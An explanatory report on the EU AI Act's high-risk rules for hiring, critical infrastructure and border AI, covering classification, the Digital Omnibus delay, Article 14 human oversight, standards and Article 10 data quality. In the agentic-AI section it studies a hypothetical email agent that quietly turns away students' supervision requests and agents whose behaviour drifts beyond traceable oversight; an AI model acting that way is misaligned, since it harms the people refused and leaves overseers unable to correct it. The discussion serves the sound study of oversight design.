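# Human oversight and data quality rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, recruitment and border control

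## Which AI systems count as high-risk, and who has duties?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and imposes no specific duties on most AI software. Between these two groups are "high-risk" systems, which companies and public authorities may sell and use only if the systems meet set requirements. The human oversight requirement is that people must be able to monitor a system while it runs, and to disregard, override or stop it. The data requirement is that developers must train and test the system on data that suit its purpose. Both requirements cover AI in hiring, in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and in border control. Neither applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known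 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 in these three areas.

### From developer to user

Suppose a software company develops a program that scores job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. It sells the program under its own brand to a supermarket chain, whose recruiters consult the scores when deciding whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the *provider* because it developed the system and placed it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. The individual recruiter is neither, since she works under the chain's authority.

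Suppose an electricity network operator hires an engineering firm to build a program that monitors grid sensor readings and alerts the control room to anomalies. The operator runs the program on its own network under its own name, which makes it both the provider and the deployer. It is a provider even though nothing has been sold to the public, because the definition includes an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts it into service. The engineering firm is only a supplier, with a narrower duty to give the operator the information it needs. If the firm had instead marketed the program to network operators under its own brand, the firm would be the provider and the operators would be deployers.

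Most of the duties fall on the provider, and a deployer can become one without meaning to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the three ways an organisation can take on a provider's duties under Article 25: putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

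Any personnel department with a subscription to a general-purpose chatbot could do the last of these. If the supermarket chain sets the chatbot to rank applicants, who counts as the provider of the resulting hiring tool depends on the chatbot's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines by what the chatbot's provider has written in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission takes the view that a seller that presents its system as good for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, has included those uses in the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service will not help if the advertising shows the product sorting job applicants. But if the exclusion is clear and consistent across all the materials, an employer that ignores it has changed the purpose, and the provider's duties pass to the employer.

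### Two routes to high-risk status

The high-risk rules apply only to software that is an AI system, which under the Act means that it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience would probably not qualify.

Article 6 contains two routes into the high-risk class. Under the first, which is based on product safety law, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, and if that product must be assessed by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. AI in a machine can still be high-risk by this route, but since the Digital Omnibus most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead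 write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The other route runs through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, and it is the one that catches most of the systems at issue in hiring, infrastructure and border control. The relevant entries are these:

- Point 2 covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
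- Point 4 covers AI for recruiting and selecting people, including targeted job advertisements, and AI for managing them once hired: decisions on promotion or dismissal, the allocation of tasks by personal traits, the monitoring of performance.
- Point 7 covers four uses by or for migration and border authorities: polygraphs and similar tools, assessing the risks posed by people who want to enter or stay, helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and detecting or identifying people (but not checking travel documents).

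Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. The Commission can change the list only by a formal procedure, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission's first review, in May 2026, found no immediate need to do so. Listing a use does not make it lawful, so a border agency that wants to use an AI polygraph must still find a legal basis for it elsewhere.

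The CV scorer clearly falls under point 4. The grid monitor is harder to classify because its status depends on whether it is a safety component, and the draft guidelines contain examples of grid anomaly detection that support either answer.

### The filter for minor tasks

A literal reading of Annex III would sweep in a good deal of clerical software. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if it fulfils any one of four conditions:

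1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of a human activity already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

All four exceptions rest on the idea that such systems do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants them read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its examples, software that scans visa files, converts them into text, sorts the pages into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates is doing a procedural task. It loses the exception if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is a value judgement. Similarly, a system that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to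 a benefits claim is preparing the decision, while one that recommends an outcome is taking part in it. The exception for improving finished work covers polishing or verifying it, but not producing a substantially different answer.

The filter cannot exempt an Annex III system that performs *profiling* of people, and this is the main limit on its use in hiring and border control. The Act takes the term from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. AI systems always meet the automation requirement, but they don't all evaluate people. A customs program that estimates the risk of a shipment from its container number, route and payment method is not profiling, because it evaluates goods. Grouping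 people by age or height need not be profiling either, if nobody draws conclusions from it.

The CV scorer uses personal data to predict who will do a job well. That is profiling, so it cannot pass the filter, however minor its role. The same applies to a tool that rates travellers by risk. In recruitment, only software such as interview schedulers could pass. The grid monitor measures voltages and does not profile people, so the profiling bar does not apply, but its provider would still have to satisfy one of the four conditions.

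The provider decides whether its system meets a condition for exemption from the high-risk category. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, and register the system in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can demand the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but the entry no longer has to summarise why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk. A rejected applicant or a journalist can still look up which condition the provider invoked, but only the authorities can demand the file containing its reasoning.

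### A human in the loop is no exit

Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, classification depends on a system's purpose, even when a person takes the final decision. A CV scorer has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter reviews its scores, so a provider cannot remove it from the high-risk class simply by adding a reviewer. In borderline cases, the extent of human involvement can be evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory.

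Adding a human overseer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class, because Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If adding one did so, every provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer be bound by it or by the rules on data, documentation and accuracy.

Under the draft, the Commission would also treat connected modules as a single system wherever together they materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes "agentic" AI, in which several programs coordinate their actions. For example, one module might extract qualifications from CVs, another match them with vacancies, and a software agent send out the invitations. The first and last might seem clerical on their own, but a part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the outputs that shape the decision. That test is hard to meet because a CV parser's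 output is usually passed to another program, and if that program ranks candidates, the parser is no longer exempt. The draft leaves the question of which company counts as the provider when an employer combines modules from several vendors to separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission was still preparing when it issued the draft.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers and authorities will probably rely on them anyway, for lack of case law. The guidelines had been due in February 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, but no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

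### The duties, and who checks them

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life (Article 9), meet the data requirements (Article 10), keep technical documentation (Article 11), build in automatic logging (Article 12), give deployers usable instructions (Article 13), make human oversight possible (Article 14), and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Employers must also tell the workforce before using the system at work. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

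Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A border agency must therefore carry out the assessment, and so must a public hospital that uses a CV scorer to recruit nurses. An ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket chain, does not have to, although it may well need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Article 27 also excludes critical infrastructure, so a network operator does not have to do the assessment even if the state owns it.

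For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider itself verifies that it has met its obligations. Under Article 43, providers of hiring, infrastructure and most border systems follow a procedure called internal control. The provider compares its own quality management and technical documentation with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. According to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, outside assessment bodies have a role within Annex III only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces.

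Self-certification is common in EU product law, but it depends on clear technical standards and an authority that can inspect, and in this case both were late. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so providers that autumn had no harmonised standard for certifying their human oversight or training data.

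Member states were also slow to designate the authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, checked in the summer of 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the twenty-seven countries. The entries for Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania were confirmed, and those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were provisional.

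### The new timetable

The European Union gives these two delays as its reasons for the Digital Omnibus. It argues that without standards, guidance and national authorities, complying by the original date would have cost more than was justified. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. The amended Articles 111 and 113 set the following dates.

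| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including hiring, infrastructure and borders | From 2 December 2027 (before: 2 August 2026) |
| Products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 (before: 2 August 2027) |
| Systems already on the market or in service on the relevant date | Only once they undergo "significant changes in their designs" |
| The same, but meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

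AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases have separate rules, which give those in place before 2 August 2027 until 31 December 2030 to comply.

A recital explains that existing systems are counted by type and model, not by individual copy. If the software company sells the first copy of its CV scorer in November 2027, it may keep selling that model to new customers in 2029 or 2035 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, provided the design stays the same. The border agency's system must comply by August 2030, but there is no end date for private deployers, so the supermarket's system may never have to.

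A vendor that retrains its model every few months may soon make a change that counts as significant. But the Omnibus does not define "significant", and the recital refers in one sentence to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to a "significant change", which are different tests. A vendor with an old model therefore has room to argue that a change is not significant, and some reason to leave the model as it is.

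### The dispute over the delay

The two EU-level data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. They supported simplification in principle but worried about postponing the core rules while AI was changing so quickly, and they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. They also opposed the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems that pass through the filter. Legislators kept the registration requirement, with a shortened entry, but did not keep the original date as the authorities had asked. Civil society groups, including the network European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package that included the Omnibus as a retreat from digital rights.

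The defenders of the delay are right about readiness. The draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk came out less than eleven weeks before the original date, and a duty protects few people if nobody can interpret it and nobody enforces it. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Omnibus a targeted intervention that left the core obligations alone, which is fair for systems that come to market after the new dates.

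The original Article 111 exempted existing systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The amended version ties the exemption to the new starting dates, so every hiring tool launched in the sixteen months between the old and new dates is also exempt, and may remain so. For these tools, the effect is closer to a lasting exemption than a postponement. The legislators could have moved the starting date without moving the cut-off, but they chose to spare vendors from having to design for requirements whose standards did not yet exist.

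The extra time also does not guarantee that the missing standards and guidance will arrive. The recitals call on the Commission to have them ready "in due time", but the new dates are fixed and apply even if the Commission is late.

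## What must a human overseer be able to do?

The first duty in Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is that providers must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty without changing its wording, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

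The aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data, testing and documentation. Oversight also has to work under foreseeable misuse. Even if the provider instructs recruiters to treat the CV scorer's output as one factor among several, it can expect some busy recruiters to invite the top twenty candidates and never open the other files, and it must design the system with that in mind.

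Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, alone or together. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a warning when a CV is in a language the scorer was not tested on. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of rejected applications, and must describe that measure in the instructions for use. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

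### The five abilities

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
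3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or stop it by a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification.

The first ability depends on what the provider discloses. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's tested accuracy, any known circumstances that affect it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. A recruiter who doesn't know that the scorer handles foreign degrees badly has no reason to question a low score for an engineer who trained in Lagos. She also needs to know what the score means, such as whether a 72 is an estimated probability of success in the job or a rank among this week's applicants, because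 she should respond differently to each.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but not that they be free of it. Awareness may or may not change what they do.

The power to override means little if it is too hard to use. For example, a screen might let a recruiter accept a score with one click but require a written justification and a manager's signature to depart from it. Formally, the recruiter can do either. The list of abilities does not plainly forbid this design, and the best argument against it is the word "effectively" in Article 14(1).

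How to halt a system safely also depends on what it is used for. The supermarket chain can stop the scorer and have its recruiters go back to reading CVs, but a control room that switches off the program that monitors its sensors loses its alarms, so it can do this safely only if it has a fallback.

### What the deployer must do

The provider only has to make oversight possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. On a natural reading, a well-trained recruiter lacks authority if only her manager may depart from the ranking, and lacks support if her schedule leaves no time to read the files. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, and employers will rely on that freedom when somebody questions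 their staffing.

The deployer must also monitor the system in use, following the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A pattern of women receiving lower scores than equally qualified men would probably be such a reason. The deployer must immediately report serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool can fall into the last category.

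Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may have none to show an applicant who complains in the eighth month. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, so a recruiter who enters badly scanned CVs into a scoring system cannot blame the vendor alone.

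Employers must give the required advance notice to both their workers and workers' representatives. Article 26(11) separately protects people outside the workforce. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them so. A job applicant is therefore entitled to know that a scorer is in use, though for law enforcement a different directive governs what the authorities must disclose.

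### The right to an explanation

Article 86 goes beyond notice and gives an affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

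Under this article, the rejected applicant thus has a claim against the supermarket chain but not against the software company. She can ask how much the score counted, but she has no right to see how the model computed it. The right also indirectly affects oversight, because an employer must find out what role the scorer played before describing it. The employer's claim that a recruiter reviewed every case would be hard to defend if the logs show that the recruiter accepted every score.

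The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not apply where EU or national law lawfully restricts it, or where other EU law already provides it. It also does not cover critical infrastructure. Most systems under point 2 of Annex III act on pumps, valves and switches, so there is usually no individual decision to explain. But if a network operator cuts off one district in an emergency on a program's advice, the residents cannot use Article 86 to learn why their district was chosen.

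The starting date of this right is less clear than that of the other duties. In its recitals, the European Union postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which keeps the general date of 2 August 2026. The right may already apply formally, but it has little to apply to in practice because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions.

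### Taking part in a decision and supervising it

The supermarket chain could hold back every invitation and rejection until a recruiter clicks a button, or it could let the system send them automatically while a recruiter watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. The human is commonly said to be "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second, but people use these terms loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to distinguish them by cause and effect.

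Baum and Laux classify a person's involvement by asking whether the process would still produce decisions without her. If it would not, her involvement is *constitutive*, because every case needs her action. If it would, but she could have changed or prevented the result, her involvement is *corrective*. Engineers have long ranked automation on a scale of levels, where a computer that acts only if a person approves sits one step below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role, because if she does nothing, the first computer does not act and the second does.

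Requiring a person to approve every decision can be worthless as a safeguard, because a recruiter can click "approve" three hundred times without reading and improve none of the decisions. Baum and Laux therefore define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the operation consciously and is in a position to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. This explains why Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which this recruiter does not provide. She would satisfy a rule that only required somebody to be present, which is how many read Article 22 of the GDPR on "solely" automated decisions.

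They go further and hold that all oversight is corrective, so a person oversees a process only to the extent that she is outside it. This is too strict as a reading of the Act, though they do not offer it as one. Article 14(4) singles out systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so the legislators evidently had in mind overseers who also decide. In a small firm, the recruiter who uses the CV scorer is the only person who could oversee it.

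The distinction is more useful as a warning about that recruiter. She has to fill vacancies, which the scorer helps her do, and she is also supposed to notice when it goes wrong. After long use, she may also come to judge candidates as the scorer does. The paper gives the example of an intensive-care clinician who oversees an early-warning system and whose sense of which patients are in danger has, over time, come from the system's predictions. Even when she overrides an alert, she is not a fully independent check on the system. Baum and Laux suggest two remedies, though they think neither removes the conflict: a second overseer higher up who takes no part in individual decisions, and a design that shows the front-line user where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

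Another reason for the second overseer is that some faults do not appear in any single case. A recruiter who reads one woman's application and finds a score of 58 plausible cannot see that the scorer marks women down by five points on average. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, divides oversight into layers. Some people correct individual outputs in real time, others study aggregated results over days or weeks and have the system retrained, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Article 14 does not prescribe such layers, but one person at one screen seems unlikely to detect every anomaly that the first ability covers.

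### How effective is effective?

The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, no maximum caseload and no minimum time for a review. An employer could give one recruiter two and a half hours to review 300 scored applications, which is thirty seconds each, without breaching any express limit. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" loosens the duty further, because a provider can argue that a given ability matters less for its product.

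Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A control room may have seconds to respond to an alarm, while an asylum file can take hours, so no single number would suit both. There is also no agreed way to measure success. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and list three ways it can do so, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the system fails. They can spot its errors and decide whether to override them. Or they can rely on it in the right cases and correct it in the rest, so that person and system together perform better than either would alone. A provider that designs for the first will build something very different from one that designs for the third, and both could call the result effective. Baum and Laux add that there is no established standard for what is "safe enough".

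Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test their systems before sale against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance. The tests must ensure compliance with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those in Article 14. Read literally, this means that the provider must choose a measure of effective oversight, such as the share of planted errors that trained recruiters find, and set a pass mark. But the provider chooses both and, for most Annex III systems, certifies its own compliance. The accuracy that the provider must declare under Article 15 is that of the system, so a buyer may never learn how well recruiters perform when using it.

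The software company could also set a caseload limit in its instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges deployers to follow. If it wrote that one recruiter should review at most forty scores an hour, the supermarket chain would have to comply. But the company has little commercial reason to set a limit, since that would make its product look slower than a competitor's.

### The standard that should fill the gaps

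Providers would normally look to a harmonised standard for this kind of detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The European standards bodies have since moved transparency and human oversight out of that document and into a new Part 3, whose approval the Serbian standards institute's catalogue dates to 11 March (ISS, 2026). Part 1 went out for public enquiry in May under the title "Logging", according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and now serves the record-keeping duty in Article 12 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

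The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-3, now titled "Human oversight". In Germany the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and the public could comment until 7 October, according to the catalogue entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its stated scope, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page reproduces, is terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the human oversight of AI systems. Because the draft is not specific to any sector, it is unlikely to set a recruiter's caseload or a control room's reaction time. It is also meant mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, rather than for deployers, who decide how many people oversee a system.

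Following a standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the standards bodies have dealt with comments on the draft and published a final text, and the Commission has cited that text in the EU's Official Journal. To save time, the bodies decided to let six of the most delayed AI drafts go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the enquiry stage. Nannini and colleagues give the end of 2026 as the target.

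Until the harmonised standards are approved, providers can follow the recommendations in *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a practical interim guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA planned to revise the guide after the Omnibus. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was also in preparation when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) surveyed the field.

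### Two training duties

The Omnibus changed Article 4, but this did not weaken Article 14. Article 4 concerns *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, and to everyone who operates the systems on their behalf. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy. Since July 2026 they need only take measures "to support the development" of literacy, and they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

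The European Union justified the change by pointing to the burden on smaller companies and to reports from businesses that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, must adopt recommendations.

The training duty for overseers is in Article 26(2), which the Omnibus did not change. An employer meets its literacy duty under Article 4 by running a sensible course, even if some staff learn little from it, but Article 26(2) requires the particular people it assigns to oversight to have the necessary competence and training. If the recruiter did not learn what she needed from the course, the employer has to train her again or appoint somebody else. The new sentence about not guaranteeing any level of literacy does not cover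 overseers' training, because it begins with the words "This obligation" and so refers only to the literacy duty.

The difference will matter most for the exempt hiring tools from before December 2027. Article 26(2) does not cover them, so the Act requires no training for their users beyond the softened literacy duty.

### Systems that act in many steps

Article 14 works best when the overseer sees an output on the screen and has a moment to judge it. AI agents offer few such moments because they plan a task, call other software and carry out a series of actions without human approval for each one. The Act does not use the term "agent", but Nannini and colleagues show that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system. Providers must therefore make effective oversight possible for high-risk agents, such as one that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejections.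 As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why ordinary supervision fails here. In their example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she looks only at summaries every few weeks, she may discover too late that the agent has been turning away students who asked for supervision, through refusals that were trivial individually but harmful together.

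They propose to move much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The responsible person draws up an agenda of rules, limits and values, and sets the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to her, for example when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The agent then plans and acts within those limits. Afterwards she reviews the record of what it did and the reasons it produced, and revises the agenda for the next round. In the example, she would add that requests for supervision always come to her. She still intervenes live, but at points she has chosen beforehand.

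The same idea applies to machines too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking, as Baum and Laux observe, but a person can set the distance at which it triggers and adjust that distance based on experience.

Baum and colleagues match the scheme to the abilities in Article 14(4). A readable record of the agent's actions helps the overseer understand and monitor it, and an agenda that gives reasons as well as rules helps with interpretation. The power to revise that agenda, along with built-in tripwires, helps her override or stop the agent. Their list omits automation bias, which matters because an overseer can over-trust the agent's own account of why it acted as easily as she could over-trust a score. The fourth ability, to override the output "in any particular situation", is also a problem, because once the agent has sent a rejection and another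 candidate has taken the job, revising the agenda does not reverse the decision.

The division of legal responsibility is also unsettled. Setting the limits appears to be the deployer's task under Article 26, while the provider must design an agent that can follow them. But a deployer that extensively rewrites an agent's rules might "substantially modify" the system and so become its provider, a question Baum and colleagues leave open. They also concede that agendas and inspection records can satisfy an auditor without changing anything. Their account is built for a single person directing an agent, and they do not claim that it extends to institutions without further work. Employers, network operators and border agencies are all institutions, so the theory is least complete for the cases that matter most under the Act.

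Judging from the record of deployed agents, they think present systems do not meet the conditions for this kind of oversight. They conclude that where effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those conditions, organisations should defer deployment until systems can meet them. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. An employer unwilling to wait could let the agent book interviews within fixed limits but require a recruiter to approve every rejection. The recruiter would again have a decision to judge, but the employer would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

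## What must the training and test data be like?

Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the data that providers use to build a system. It therefore applies earlier than human oversight, which can catch a bad score only after the system has produced it. How strict these requirements are depends largely on a few qualifying words that legislators added between the first draft of 2021 and the final text of 2024.

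### Training, validation and test data

Developers train a CV scorer on many past applications instead of writing its rules by hand. Each application has a *label* that records its outcome, such as whether the employer hired the person. A learning program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels well.

Suppose the software company has 100,000 such applications. It might use 80,000 as training data, 10,000 as validation data and 10,000 as test data. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used to fit the "learnable parameters", which are the internal numbers. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained model and to tune the settings that developers choose, such as how complex the model may become. One aim is to prevent *overfitting*, where a model memorises quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.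 Test data are used for an independent evaluation, which should confirm before sale that the system performs as expected.

Test data can easily lose its independence. If developers build fifty versions of the scorer and keep the one that does best on the test data, they have in effect used that data for tuning, and the chosen version's test score will overstate how well it performs.

Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. If a provider builds a system without training a model, for instance from rules an expert wrote, the article covers only the test data.

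### How the provider must manage the data

Article 10(2) requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose, and lists eight matters they must address. For the CV scorer they would work out roughly as follows:

- (a) The relevant design choices. The company has to decide what the scorer will predict, for example whom recruiters would invite, or who would still be in the job after a year.
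- (b) How and where the company obtained the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Somebody who sent a CV to one shop in 2019 did not send it to train software.
- (c) Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating. If the company discards CVs with unexplained gaps as faulty records, it may discard many parents who took leave.
- (d) Assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A manager's rating may stand for how well an employee did the job, but it also reflects how well the two got on.
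- (e) Whether the data the company needs are available, sufficient in quantity and suitable.
- (f) Possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.
- (g) Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.
- (h) Gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and ways to address them.

Point (d) matters a great deal in hiring, where a label such as "hired" may reflect the prejudices of past recruiters. Point (f) emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their own future inputs. If the supermarket chain hires only people with high scores, next year's data will show only how those people performed, so it will contain no examples that could correct the scorer's mistakes about the people it marked down.

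These duties require examination and action, but the Act does not state how much bias may remain afterwards. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for naming no measure of fairness. The omission matters because the common measures can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A scorer that advances exactly the qualified applicants satisfies *equal opportunity*, which requires that qualified men and women advance at the same rate. But it advances 60% of all the men and 40% of all the women, so it fails *demographic parity*, which requires those rates to be equal. To advance 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and advance ten unqualified women. If the labels came from past recruiters, the figures of 60 and 40 may also be wrong.

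Point (f) refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, which brings in the equality directives, but they do not contain a formula for measuring discrimination either. Until a standard or a court chooses a measure, a provider can report whichever one suits its product.

### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

Article 10(3) sets the quality criteria. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required the data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called some of these requirements steep, since datasets often fall far short of them. They also noted that a recital softened the criteria by asking only that the data meet them "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. But a recital helps to interpret an article and cannot override it, so providers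 would have had to rely on a court to read the article generously.

Four scholars of law, strategy and economics raised a more basic objection in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the criteria, alone and in combination, were incompatible with the statistical concepts behind machine learning, and that a law that in effect demanded perfect data could discourage firms from investing in AI.

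Negotiators in the Council, which represents the member states, had already proposed softening the wording in January 2022 because no dataset can be completely free of errors. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the Council's formal position later that year made the data quality requirements "more technically feasible". Parliament's 2023 wording, which the law firm Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* discusses, instead required data to be "sufficiently representative" and "appropriately vetted for errors". This would have turned the criterion on errors into a duty to check for them, which an inspector could verify from the provider's records.

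Under the final text, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". "Sufficiently" is a weaker qualifier than "to the best extent possible", and relevance is qualified only by the reference to purpose.

This requirement is achievable, but its wording is stricter than Parliament's in one respect. The Act does not specify whether "possible" takes account of cost, so a strict authority might say that a cleaner dataset was possible because a company with enough money could have three people recheck every label. The non-binding summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits the qualifier and still states that datasets must be "free of errors".

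### What the criteria can mean

Kretschmer and colleagues consider the relevance requirement redundant, because a system trained on data that do not correlate with the desired output will not work. They overlook data that correlate for the wrong reason. An applicant's postcode may predict whom a shop hired in the past even if it has no bearing on who can do the job. Since the Act ties relevance to the intended purpose, a provider could not justify using the postcode merely by showing that it improves predictions.

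Kretschmer and colleagues point out that completeness has at least three possible meanings. A dataset could contain one attribute for the entire population, every attribute for one person, or every attribute for everybody. Only the last would give the full truth, and employers cannot have it because they do not learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. A workable reading would be that few entries are missing and no type of applicant is absent.

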